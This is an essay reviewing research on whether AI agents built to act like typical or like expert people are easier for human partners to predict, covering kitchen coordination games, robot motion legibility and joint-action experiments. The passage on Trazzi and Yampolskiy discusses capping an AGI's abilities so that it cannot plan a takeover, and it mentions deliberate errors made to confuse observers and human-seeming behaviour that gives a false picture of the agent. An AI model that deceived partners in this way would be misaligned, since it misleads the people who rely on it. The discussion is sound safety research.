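# Typical or expert behaviour: which makes an AI agent easier for people to predict and work with?

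## What "typical", "expert" and "predictable" mean

When two people cook together in a narrow kitchen, each has to guess the other's next step. If one turns to the stove with a full pot, the other must be out of the way, and there is rarely time to discuss it. People manage because they have a rough idea of what a cook does next. Suppose an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, replaces one of the cooks. Its designers can model it on ordinary cooks, model it on very good cooks, or let it find whatever way of working produces the most meals. Does modelling it on ordinary cooks make it easier for the remaining human to anticipate and work with? *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulation of this situation adapted from the video game *Overcooked*, and one of its kitchens is so cramped that the two cooks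 collide very easily.

The answer matters to anyone who supervises a machine or shares a workspace with one. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) trace most of the serious failures between machines and their operators to confusion over the machine's mode and to "automation surprises", in which the operator is wrong about what the machine is about to do. A supervisor who cannot predict an agent has to watch its every step, so the agent saves much less labour than it was supposed to.

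"Ordinary" has several meanings, and whether ordinary behaviour is predictable depends on which one is meant, so the claim that it is predictable isn't true by definition.

### Three readings of "typical"

Engineers use the word "policy" for the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. A policy often gives a probability for each possible action instead of naming a single one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the soup is on the stove and 50% of cooks would now fetch a plate, 30% would start the next soup and 20% would wait. What does a typical cook do?

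"Typical" can mean doing what cooks most commonly do, in which case an agent built to be typical fetches a plate every time. Real cooks as a group don't behave like that, since half of them do something else.

Typical behaviour can also mean a random draw from what people in the population do. The agent then fetches a plate 50% of the time, starts a soup 30% of the time and waits 20% of the time. Over many kitchens, its record would look the same as the population's. In any single kitchen it is an odd colleague, because it may draw again for every soup and so act like a different person each time.

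The third reading refers to one particular cook of median skill, who has their own habits. This cook may be one of those who wait, in which case a stranger would guess wrong about them at first but hardly ever by the tenth soup.

Choosing among these is a problem for anyone who builds such agents. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a doctoral thesis on decision-making styles in video games, opens its discussion of human-like agents by asking which humans to imitate. It describes human-like behaviour as "not a unified or convex set". A set is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. Human behaviour often fails that test, so averaging what different people do is risky because the result may not be human-like.

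An agent can match people's statistics closely and still do something that no person does. Suppose half of drivers pass an obstacle in the middle of the road one metre to the left, and half pass it one metre to the right. The mean path runs straight into the obstacle. A learning program will choose that path if it picks the sideways position x that minimises the average squared distance from the recorded drivers, because the error, ½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1, is smallest at x = 0, where the obstacle is. Lin lists this "mode averaging" among the known faults of simple imitation. A program that outputs separate probabilities for "left" and "right" avoids the average, but if it draws again at every instant, it can set off to the left and then swerve right.

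### Expert, extreme and optimised behaviour

Expert behaviour is what the most skilled people at a task do. It is easy to confuse with extreme behaviour, which is any behaviour far from what most people do, skilled or not. Driving very slowly along an empty motorway, for example, is extreme but not expert. An expert may act like everybody else in most situations and differ only in a few that matter.

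The word "expert" can mislead in research on imitation, where it often means just the person whose actions the program copies. Carroll and colleagues define imitation as learning from "expert demonstrations", but the players they recorded were people who used a web page to play with one another. In three of the five kitchens, most of the models trained on those recordings scored about as well as an average human.

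An optimised agent, one that searches for whatever earns the highest score, need not resemble the average person or the expert. Lin gives an example from work on a commercial racing game. Human players averaged 41.9 seconds a lap, and a professional took 35.4. An agent rewarded for speed fell between them at 37.4 seconds, but it zigzagged along the straights and swung wide in the corners. A second agent, rewarded for matching the situations and actions in the best human demonstrations, took 35.5 seconds and drove straight, with tight corners. A third learned from overly cautious players and took 52 seconds. An agent's skill level therefore reveals little about how it behaves. Lap times also don't show whether another driver could have predicted where any of these cars would go next.

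### Predictability and legibility

An agent's predictability is how much probability a partner gives to the action that the agent then takes. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, turn this into a score for a whole movement of N steps, when the observer already knows the goal:

predictability = (1/N) × log p(movement | goal, situation)

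Here p stands for the observer's expectations. The score is zero if the observer was certain of every step, and it falls as the steps become more surprising. Because of the logarithm, one very surprising step lowers the score a lot. Suppose an observer gives three steps a probability of 0.8 each and the fourth a probability of 0.01. The average score is about the same as if the observer had given all four steps a probability of 0.27. This fits a remark by Pagliarani and colleagues that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials.

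Legibility is how quickly an observer can infer the goal from the start of the movement. The inference runs the other way, from action to goal:

legibility = ∫ w(t) p(goal | movement up to time t) dt ÷ ∫ w(t) dt

The weight w(t) shrinks as time passes, so an agent scores well if the observer settles on the right goal early.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that legibility and predictability can conflict. The standard example is a hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. An observer who knows which object the hand is after expects it to go straight there, so the straight path is predictable. An observer who doesn't know learns little from the first half of that path, because it would suit either object. A path that bows outwards, away from the wrong object, is more legible because it reveals the goal early, but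 it is less predictable because observers don't expect it.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested this on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB and a human arm. One group imagined the movement, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale of 1 to 7. The straight path scored 0.8 points higher. Another group stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and the bowed path scored higher on a combined measure of speed and correctness. Both effects were small. In another experiment with the dot, bowing the path more stopped helping past a certain point, and with very wide curves viewers began to suspect that the dot was heading for neither object.

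For the present question, the most useful result is that HERB's straight path, contrary to expectation, was no more predictable than the bowed one. Five more people were asked how they thought HERB would reach, and each imagined a different movement. One thought the hand would come in from the side because it would otherwise knock over the other object, another that the robot would be more careful than a human, and a third that it would move one joint at a time. Five people is very few, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that predictability depends on what people expect of the particular agent, and what they expect of a robot may not be what a person would do.

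Which agent counts as more predictable therefore depends largely on where p comes from. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that observers expect efficiency, and scored each movement as exp(−C), where C is its cost, for instance its length. The most predictable movement is then by definition the lowest-cost one, which favours the optimised agent. Pagliarani and colleagues propose to collect movements that people would themselves choose or endorse, and to treat these as evidence of what they would find predictable in a robot. This approach favours the typical agent. Both methods rest on assumptions about observers, and Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their estimates proxies that need checking against what people actually anticipate.

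Predictability also covers more than movement. If a household robot picks up a knife, legibility is whether its owner can tell that it means to slice vegetables; predictability, in the example of Fisac and colleagues, is whether they can tell in which order it will slice them. These researchers define it as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions infers all the remaining ones:

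P(remaining actions | starting state, goal, first t actions)

With t = 0, the observer has to guess the whole plan before the robot moves. With t = 1, the observer sees the first step before guessing the rest, and this can change which plan is best. In one layout, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 an obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. Starting at target 1 looks a little strange, but the observer can then be fairly sure that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow. A partner who has to commit before the robot moves would prefer the shortest route, while one who can wait for a single step would prefer the route that starts at target 1.

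An agent can be predictable even when the observer doesn't know its goal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an office robot that may be delivering coffee or mail. It can move only down, left or right and cannot revisit a square. One detour is equally bad for both errands, so it doesn't reveal the goal, but it leaves only one way to continue, so the observer knows exactly where the robot will go. They reserve the word "explicable" for behaviour that fits what the observer already believes about the agent. A route that is ideal for both errands is explicable, but the observer may still be unable to predict how it ends.

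The team's score is separate from all of these quantities. Carroll and colleagues count the soups a pair delivers and call the total a proxy for coordination, which is reasonable in a kitchen where collisions waste time. But the total can rise because the agent is quick on its own or because it adapts to whatever the human does, and adaptation seemed to explain the gains in their study. In either case, the human may be no better at predicting the agent than before. Conversely, an agent that never moves is perfectly predictable but delivers nothing.

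### Two uses for a model of people

To build an agent around human behaviour, designers first need a model of that behaviour. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which means recording people doing the task and training a program to reproduce what they did in each situation. The clones in Carroll and colleagues took in the state of the kitchen and gave a probability for each of six actions (four moves, waiting, and using whatever the cook is facing). They learned from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Clones are known to compound their errors, as Lin explains. They are trained only on situations that people got into, so a small error can put them in an unfamiliar situation, where they choose worse actions and drift further. Some of the kitchen clones got stuck walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that freed them with a random action.

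Designers can then use the clone in two ways. They can use it as the agent itself, which then imitates people, or as a training partner with which the agent learns by trial and error what works best. If ordinary cooks tend to fetch a plate when the soup is on, the first agent fetches plates too. The second learns that its partner will probably fetch the plate, so it chops onions instead. This second agent is adapted to typical behaviour but doesn't behave typically itself, and its training doesn't reward it for being easy for people to predict. An experiment in which it does well therefore supports the claim that machines should know what ordinary people do, but not, by itself, the claim that they should act like them.

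The usual alternative is self-play, in which the agent trains with copies of itself and no human data. This works very well in contests such as Go, but in joint tasks it tends to produce private conventions. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of doing something, and it succeeds only if both partners use it. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Two copies of the agent understand each other perfectly, but a human partner wouldn't know what the hints meant.

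Testing with real people is slow, so researchers often use a human proxy, a model that stands in for them. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two and trained a clone on each half. They trained the agents with the first clone and tested them with the second, which guards against an agent that has merely memorised its training partner. However, such a clone chooses an action from the state of the kitchen without explicitly forecasting what its partner will do, so playing with it produces a score but doesn't measure how predictable the agent is.

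### How far from human behaviour?

To state how closely an agent keeps to human behaviour, researchers often use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are equal:

KL(agent, people) = Σ agent(a) × log [agent(a) ÷ people(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. In the imaginary kitchen, with natural logarithms, the agent that draws at random from the population has a divergence of 0. The one that always fetches a plate has a divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.69, and the one that always waits has log(1 ÷ 0.2), or 1.61. An agent that did something no cook does would have an infinite divergence. Some game-playing agents lose reward in proportion to this divergence, which keeps them near human play while they look for stronger moves.

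It is tempting to read a low divergence as high predictability. A short piece of algebra shows the gap. If a partner expects the agent to act as people do, then on average

log-probability the partner gives to the agent's action = −(agent's own randomness) − KL(agent, people)

where the randomness is the entropy of the agent's policy, which is zero for an agent that always does the same thing. The random-draw agent scores −1.03, all of it from its own randomness. The plate-fetcher scores −0.69. So the agent that copies the population exactly is harder to forecast than the one that only ever does the most common thing. The agent modelled on a cook who waits does worst at the first meeting, at −1.61. But partners learn. After enough soups the plate-fetcher and the waiter both approach a perfect score of zero, and the random-draw agent, if it keeps drawing afresh, stays at −1.03 however long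 the two work together.

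## The arguments for typical and for expert behaviour

That calculation assumed that the partner expects the agent to act as people do. Most of the case for typical behaviour consists of reasons to accept this assumption. People spend their lives among ordinary people and have learned what to expect from them. In an unfamiliar situation, they can ask what they would do in the other person's place, which gives good forecasts as long as the other person resembles them. Ordinary people also share conventions, such as passing on the same side or letting whoever arrived first go first. A partner can use all of this to predict a typical agent from the start, without having to learn how it behaves.

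One argument for expert behaviour is that experts make fewer mistakes and have settled habits, so they should vary less than ordinary people, which makes them easier to predict. Another is that people seem to expect others to act sensibly. If a partner expects efficient action, the agent that acts most efficiently will surprise them least.

Each of these premises is at least partly true, but several support a narrower conclusion than that the agent should be typical or that it should be expert.

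### What people expect of a machine

Experience with ordinary people helps someone work with an AI agent only if they apply it to the agent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used a guessing game with a £3 prize to test whether people do this. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will choose at random should expect an average of about 50 and choose roughly 33. A player who thinks the others will choose 33 should choose 22, and so on down to zero, which perfectly rational players choose if they expect each other to be perfectly rational. A player's choice is therefore a clue to how much reasoning they expect from the others.

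The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students, but 23 against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, six said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing the same number as everyone else, so that all three players could split the prize. Both chatbots chose 50.

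Every student played against people first, so some may have understood the game better by the time they played the chatbots. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that had opened with the matching game against people, the gap shrank from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Students still chose zero more often against the chatbots, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.066). The experiment also took place in April 2024 with chatbots that are now very old, and people's expectations have probably changed since. Even so, it seems likely that some people don't expect a machine to think like a person. An agent that copied the average student would also have surprised them, though less than the real chatbots did.

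People make similar adjustments for other people. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which players chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

People who predict others by asking what they would do themselves will find an agent easier to predict if it resembles them than if it resembles the population. In the imaginary kitchen, half of cooks fetch a plate when the soup is on, 30% start the next soup and 20% wait. If each cook expects others to do as they would, a cook who fetches plates will be wrong half the time about an agent that draws its actions from the population, and a cook who waits will be wrong 80% of the time. Across all cooks, the prediction is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). An agent that always fetches a plate would raise this to 50%. One that copied its current partner's habits would be easier still to predict,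 although two cooks who both fetch plates may get in each other's way.

Conventions are probably the best reason to keep an agent close to ordinary behaviour, because an agent can't work out by reasoning alone which of two equally good arrangements other people have adopted. But experts follow conventions too. A racing driver on a public road keeps to the same side as everyone else. Conventions are therefore an argument against agents that invent private codes in self-play, like the Hanabi players with their colour hints, but hardly an argument against expert agents. Conventions also vary, and Lin warns that an agent which mimics the norms of one region or group may violate the expectations of another. Pooling everybody's data doesn't solve this. An agent that learned which side to drive on from a mixture of British and French recordings, without knowing which country it was in, would be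 dangerous in both.

### Do experts vary less?

Practice removes mistakes, so if a situation has a single best action, everyone who becomes good enough will end up taking it. But many situations have several best actions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an observer who expects the agent to be optimal, and so gives every optimal plan the same probability and all other plans none. Suppose a robot has to reach a point three squares down and three squares to the right, which it can do by 20 equally short routes. The observer is right about the robot's goal and its efficiency, but gives the route it takes a probability of only 5%.

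Skill can also add options, so a chef who knows fifty recipes is harder to predict than a beginner who knows one. Lin points out that two agents can reach the same score in radically different ways, one by taking aggressive risks and the other by being conservative and methodical. The claim that "experts vary less" could mean that experts resemble one another or that each expert is consistent. The difference matters because an agent modelled on one very consistent expert may still baffle somebody used to a different one. Theory alone doesn't settle whether experts vary less, so it has to be measured task by task.

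### The efficient-observer assumption

The premise that people expect efficient action has shaped much of the research on robot movement. Dragan and colleagues took it from psychology, where the "principle of rational action" holds that people interpret behaviour as a sensible way of reaching some goal in the circumstances. The score exp(−C) from the last section, where C is the cost of a movement, is one case of a more general formula for what the observer expects:

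P(movement) ∝ exp(−β × C)

The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, names among its foundations. Among all probability distributions with the same average cost, the exponential one requires the fewest other assumptions.

The number β sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. Suppose there are only two routes, with costs of 10 and 11. The observer gives the lower-cost route a probability of 99% when β = 5, 73% when β = 1, and only 52% when β = 0.1. At β = 0, the observer considers both routes equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the probability of any suboptimal route approaches zero. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a low β can also represent an observer who can't tell apart strategies of similar cost. For any β above zero, the formula therefore makes the lowest-cost route the most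 predictable, but its lead may be tiny.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still defines the most predictable path to a known goal as the lowest-cost one. This definition does not depend on what real observers expect, which is a weakness if the aim is to find out which kind of agent people can predict.

Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, write that researchers mostly build these observer models by hand, from intuition, and warn that such models may not cope with complex environments. They propose a program that learns the observer model from examples instead. It takes many movements, each scored for how clearly it points to each possible goal, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts those scores. People could supply the scores by watching the movements and guessing the goal. In the experiments, though, the scores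 came from existing handwritten models, which the program learned to reproduce, so the results don't show what people expect. *SLOT-V* also describes work by Lamb and others, who assume instead that people read human-like movements most easily, so both sides of the dispute have their own observer models. Lamb and others use motion capture to build a controller that produces human-like movements.

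An observer must also be able to work out the efficient action. This is easy when a hand reaches across an empty table and very hard in the board game Go. Lin describes Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against a human champion in 2016, as strategically sound but "stylistically alien". When the best action is obvious, most people take it, so typical and expert agents behave alike. Assuming efficiency mainly helps people predict an expert agent in cases between these two, where people know what they ought to do but often don't do it. For example, most drivers know that they should signal before turning, and few would be puzzled by a car that always did.

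### Two sources of surprise

The arguments for typical and expert behaviour concern different parts of the same quantity. Let p be the agent's policy in some situation and q the probabilities that its partner gives to the same actions. The partner's surprise at an action a is −log₂ q(a), in units called bits. An action that the partner gave a probability of 1/2 produces 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/4 produces 2 bits. Averaged over what the agent does,

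average surprise = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

This is the identity from the end of the last section in bits, but q now stands for whatever the partner expects, whether or not people behave that way. H(p) measures the randomness of the agent's behaviour, and the KL divergence measures the mismatch between p and q.

Typical behaviour lowers the mismatch if the partner expects it, and expertise may lower the entropy if experts vary less. In the kitchen example, suppose the partner's expectations match the population's behaviour, so q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for fetching a plate, starting a soup and waiting. The table compares four agents, in bits. All the figures are illustrative.

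| Agent | Policy p | Own randomness | Mismatch at first | Surprise at first | Surprise once the partner knows its habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: draws from the population | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Expert who usually starts a soup | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.57 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Expert who usually fetches a plate | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.57 |
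| Always fetches a plate | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The expert who usually starts a soup is harder to work with at first than the typical agent, but the expert who usually fetches a plate is easier from the start, because the partner already thought that action the most likely. At a first meeting, then, expertise helps if experts do the common thing more reliably than other people, and it may hurt if they do something else.

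Once the partner has learned their habits, both experts score 0.57 bits, while the typical agent stays at 1.49 because it makes a fresh draw for every soup. The last row shows that consistency doesn't require expertise. An agent that always does the most common thing may be a mediocre cook, but it beats both experts on this measure, at first and later.

The soup-starting expert needn't stay harder to predict than the typical agent for long. Once the partner thinks there is an 11% chance that the agent has this expert's habits and an 89% chance that it is an ordinary cook, the average surprise falls to 1.49 bits, the same as for the typical agent. A partner who starts at 1% and updates correctly would reach 11% after three or four soups, since each soup provides 1.16 bits of evidence on average.

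The calculation repeats a single situation, whereas a real kitchen presents hundreds, some of them very rarely. A partner who knows exactly what the agent does with a full pot may have no idea what it will do about a fire. The partner also has to think of the right explanation for what they see, which may be harder when the agent's habits are strange. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) cites an earlier study in which familiarity with a robot arm's motion made the arm easier to predict, but the effect depended on how natural the movement was. On the other hand, Sreedharan and colleagues mention a hypothesis that a second odd action surprises people less than the first, perhaps because people have by then formed a new theory of the agent. That theory will no longer hold if a software update changes the agent's habits.

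Typical behaviour should therefore be most useful when a person works briefly with an unfamiliar agent, and in situations that seldom come up. When a person works with the same agent on routine tasks for a long time, consistency probably matters more.

### What a wrong expectation costs

Bits measure how surprising an action is, but not how much harm the surprise does. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show that the harm depends on whether the players are competing or cooperating. In both, an AI agent chooses left or right, and then a human chooses left or right. The agent wrongly assumes that the human will play optimally.

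In the competitive game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent goes right, expecting the human to limit it to 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because they can each get 8 points there if the human makes the matching move, but the human makes the other move and they each get 1 point, the worst possible outcome.

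In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst its opponent can do, so it scores at least 3 points, and more if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for the best the pair can do together, so it scores at most 8 points. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why agents that never met a human in training can still beat human experts at games like Go, and why the same training may fail in joint work. In the number-guessing game, which fits this pattern, students who expected brilliant reasoning from the chatbots were wrong, but their mistake did no harm because any number from 0 to 49 wins against two players who choose 50.

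Carroll and colleagues give an example of the same mistake in a kitchen. The human stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that isn't full yet. Because of the layout, the pair would do best if the human turned round and added an onion while the agent served the soup. Most people in that position would presumably pick up a plate. An agent that expects optimal play will head for its own supply of plates, and both cooks will end up doing the same job.

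In these examples the agent misjudges the human, but the question here is how well the human can judge the agent. The cooperative tree works just as well with the roles swapped. If a human goes left expecting optimal play, but the designers have given the machine ordinary human failings, the pair may get 1 point. A human who expects ordinary failings might avoid the left branch, and a perfect machine would then have no chance to earn the 8 points. Neither tree is an argument for typical or expert behaviour as such. The cooperative tree rewards a good match between the agent and its partner's expectations, whatever they are.

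### Agents held to human limits

Another approach is to let the agent choose its own methods but rule out anything no person could or would do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose this in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* for artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), which they want to keep at or below the level of an average person.

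Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose limiting the machine's hardware and giving it human biases. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the machine could then carry a copy of Wikipedia. Its short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory. It would also have to pause before each decision, for longer when the entropy of the options is higher, as people do. They think the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans, should stop the machine from planning a takeover successfully. Functional fixedness would make it use objects only as people use them. They admit that a machine so heavily constrained may not be capable of general intelligence, and that their design wouldn't help anyone build a safe superintelligence.

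Trazzi and Yampolskiy aim for safety, so any gain in predictability would be a side effect. A cap on ability removes some of the worst surprises, since the agent can no longer do things that no person could do. But the cap still allows many different policies. An agent with a small memory can still choose at random between fetching a plate, starting a soup and waiting. Deliberate mistakes might even make the agent harder to predict. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Alan Turing's idea that a machine could pass for human by making arithmetic errors "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". If the errors are random, they add to the agent's entropy, and a partner can't learn to expect them.

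A few of the measures would probably help. Functional fixedness narrows the agent's behaviour to things its partner has seen people do. A pause that grows with the difficulty of the choice would show the partner that the next move is in doubt. The most convincing cases in the paper come from Lars Lidén, who advises video game designers to make computer-controlled enemies move before they fire and miss with their first shot. This gives the player time to understand that a fight has started and where the attack is coming from. These handicaps work because a designer chose them to inform the player, and missing the first shot on purpose is not especially human.

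Lin proposes defining human-likeness by what it excludes, because no list of features covers everything people do. It is much easier to recognise behaviour that is clearly not human, such as shaking the camera, spinning on the spot or repeating a small movement without getting anywhere. Lin therefore penalises the agent for such behaviour and otherwise leaves it free to pursue its task.

Lin tried this in 14 games from DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional worlds that the agent sees in first person. Some agents received a general penalty, losing reward whenever they returned to a state they had visited in the previous eight steps. Others received a specific penalty for shaking and spinning. The specific penalty cut a measure of unnatural movement by at least 84% in every game, while the general penalty cut it by between 7% and 99%, depending on the game. Scores under the general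 penalty rose in five games, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. In a maze game with irreversible paths, unnatural movement fell by 99%, but the score fell from 16.6 to zero.

Lin writes that people's physical limits make their behaviour smooth, predictable and legible to others. However, the experiment measured movement and scores, not people's predictions. Pagliarani and colleagues give some reason to expect a benefit, noting that jitter and abrupt changes of plan can violate an observer's expectations even when the goal is clear. But a rule against spinning doesn't help a partner predict whether the agent will turn left or right at the next junction. If the agent turns each way half the time, the partner still has one bit of uncertainty about the turn.

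Some human traits would make an agent less predictable and harder to work with. Lin observes that an agent which hesitates, overreacts or follows through inconsistently can seem more human than a perfectly rational one. An agent that acts as people expect but works quite differently inside also gives them a wrong idea of what it is, a risk Sreedharan and colleagues raise when they compare some behaviour of this sort to a white lie. A partner who sees human pauses and clumsiness may well assume human judgement too, and keep asking what a person would do in situations where the agent no longer behaves like one.

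## Experiments in which people forecast or match a partner

In the most direct test, people would predict what three agents will do next: one built from recordings of ordinary people, one built from recordings of experts, and one that looks for the most efficient plan. Few experiments vary an agent's reference human (the person or group it is modelled on) in this way. But researchers have measured how well people forecast or match robots, other people and language models, and the results test several of the premises in the last section.

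### Guessing a robot's route

Fisac and colleagues, who devised the five-target route described earlier, had 200 people predict robots' routes online. Each robot had to visit five or six targets in a square field. It paused after zero, one or two targets, depending on the participant's group, and the participant clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. The robot then finished its route.

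Each participant met three robots of different colours. One took the shortest route. Another assumed that the observer would see its first move, and chose the route whose remainder would then be easiest to guess. The last did the same for its first two moves. All three used the exponential formula from the last section, with the length of the route as its cost and β set to 1. A robot that expects the observer to see t moves looks for the route that maximises

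exp(−β × length of the rest) ÷ Σ exp(−β × length of each possible rest)

The sum covers every order in which the robot could visit the remaining targets. It leaves out the length of the first t moves because the observer has already seen them. The robot will therefore take a long detour at the start if doing so leaves only one sensible way to finish.

The shortest route can be hard to forecast because it may be shorter than the alternatives by a margin too small for an observer to judge by eye. In an invented example, the three ways of finishing after one opening move have lengths of 10, 10.2 and 10.5, and those after another, equally long opening have lengths of 11, 14 and 15. The first opening leads to the shortest route, but an observer who has seen it gives the best finish a probability of only 41%, compared with 94% after the second opening. Fisac and colleagues derive a similar result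 for continuous movement, in which a robot should take the narrower of two passages to make its path predictable, since there are fewer reasonable ways through it.

The formula predicted people's forecasting success well, with a correlation of 0.87 between predicted and actual success rates across layouts, robots and groups. Participants who saw no moves forecast the shortest-route robot best. Those who saw one move did best with the robot that had planned for one. Those who saw two moves forecast both other robots better than the shortest-route robot, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Seeing the shortest-route robot make a second move didn't significantly improve forecasts compared with seeing only one.

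The size of these differences probably doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks. Fisac and colleagues started with 270 random layouts and dropped 94 in which at least two of the robots would have taken the same route. They then chose 15 of the remaining layouts for which the formula predicted a large gain.

The participants' stated preferences among the robots depended on what they had to forecast. People who had to guess the whole route preferred the shortest-route robot and called it "efficient" and "logical". People who had seen a move or two before guessing compared the same robot to "a dysfunctional computer". Preference didn't always follow accuracy. People who saw two moves liked the two-move robot no better than the one-move robot, and some complained about its "weird starting points", which they hadn't had to forecast. One participant who saw fewer than two moves felt that the two-move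 robot was almost "trying to trip me up on purpose".

Fisac and colleagues then brought 14 people into a room with a wheeled robot that visited five power sources marked on the floor. The participants used a phone to steer a small toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the larger robot got there. They completed more missions, and more often jammed the sensors in the right order, when the larger robot planned for one observed move than when it took the shortest route. Twelve of the 14 preferred the one-move robot. The sample was small, but the researchers didn't use only layouts that favoured the one-move robot. In some of the four layouts, the online participants had forecast the shortest-route robot better.

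These results support the assumption that people expect efficiency, at least where they can roughly see which routes are short. They also show that an agent can make itself easier to forecast without imitating anyone. It is unknown whether imitation would have worked better, because Fisac and colleagues didn't include a fourth robot that followed the routes participants had chosen through the same 15 layouts in a practice round. One participant said of the shortest-route robot that its choices were "close to what I would do", and another said of the one-move robot that "he thinks like me", so people may credit a robot with thinking like them simply because they guessed right.

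Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, came closer to comparing human and artificial targets. They wrote ten small programs that moved through a grid of walls and coloured blocks, each with its own routine, such as patrolling clockwise or carrying all the pink blocks to a corner. Ten people then acted out the same routines without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a human performance and forecast the next five. In a further study, people forecast the programs' steps in the same way.

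Jha and colleagues collected these forecasts as a benchmark for ROTE, a system that predicts behaviour by writing short programs to explain it, so they mainly compare forecasters, not the agents being forecast. ROTE did about as well as people overall. It did better when the person being forecast followed a mechanical rule, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People did much better than ROTE on the clockwise patrol and on jobs with a visible purpose, such as moving the pink blocks. People probably forecast best when they recognise what a person or program is doing, which would partly explain why strange habits may be hard to learn even when they are regular.

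### How people help each other predict

The calculations in the last section treated people's behaviour as fixed, but people change how they act when somebody has to coordinate with them. In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues asked pairs of people to coordinate key presses and found that their timing varied less than when they did the same task alone. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), who review this research in *Joint Action*, call steadier timing a "coordination smoother" and report that it improved coordination. People seem to rely on it most when they lack other information. In *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues found that participants moved faster and less variably when they couldn't see their partner, and coordinated just as accurately.

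*The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* reports an experiment in which one person pressed a button and another had to respond as fast as possible. The first person's timing was much more predictable, and the second person responded faster, when both wanted fast responses than when the first wanted to slow the second down. Predictable timing had a similar effect when a schematic hand on a screen replaced the first person, so it seems to help even when the partner is barely human and gives none of the subtle cues a real person might.

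Typical behaviour differs between people working alone and people working together. An agent that copies recordings of solo work will therefore copy variation that people suppress to help a partner. The kitchen study by Carroll and colleagues avoids this problem because its recordings came from pairs.

However, an agent that responds with steady timing can still give unpredictable answers. In *Making oneself predictable in linguistic interactions*, speakers composed definitions either together or alone. Those working together began their turns after less variable delays than those working alone. But when 55 other people tried to guess the last word of each definition, the jointly composed ones were less predictable. Differences in task difficulty probably distorted this result, so it is weak evidence that joint work makes language harder to predict.

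People also give up efficiency to help a partner. The 2017 review describes experiments in which only one of two people knew the target, and that person raised their hand higher than necessary so that the other could recognise the target sooner. The higher movement served the same purpose as the bowed path that made a robot's goal more legible. An agent that copied people in this situation would not take the most efficient path.

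### When variation is predictable

The entropy term in the last section measures only variation that a partner can't foresee. Sabu, Curioni and colleagues (2020), in *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?*, tested whether foreseeable variation also makes joint action harder. A participant and a confederate (someone working for the researchers) sat on opposite sides of a table, joined by an elastic band, with a screen blocking their view of each other. Each had to hit eight targets in sequence on their own side, as accurately as possible and at the same moment as the other.

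The confederate's targets determined how hard the band pulled. For half the participants, the distance between the two people's targets changed a lot from one step to the next, so the pull varied widely. For the other half, the pull stayed nearly constant. Over three experiments, Sabu and colleagues also changed how much of the pull participants could predict. The confederate performed a new sequence each time, repeated the same one, or changed the direction of the pull while keeping its strength the same.

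| What the participant could predict | Participants analysed | Aiming error, variable and steady partner | Gap between the two landings, variable and steady partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strength nor direction | 36 | 1.03 and 0.86 cm (p = 0.019) | 100 and 92 ms (p = 0.0503) |
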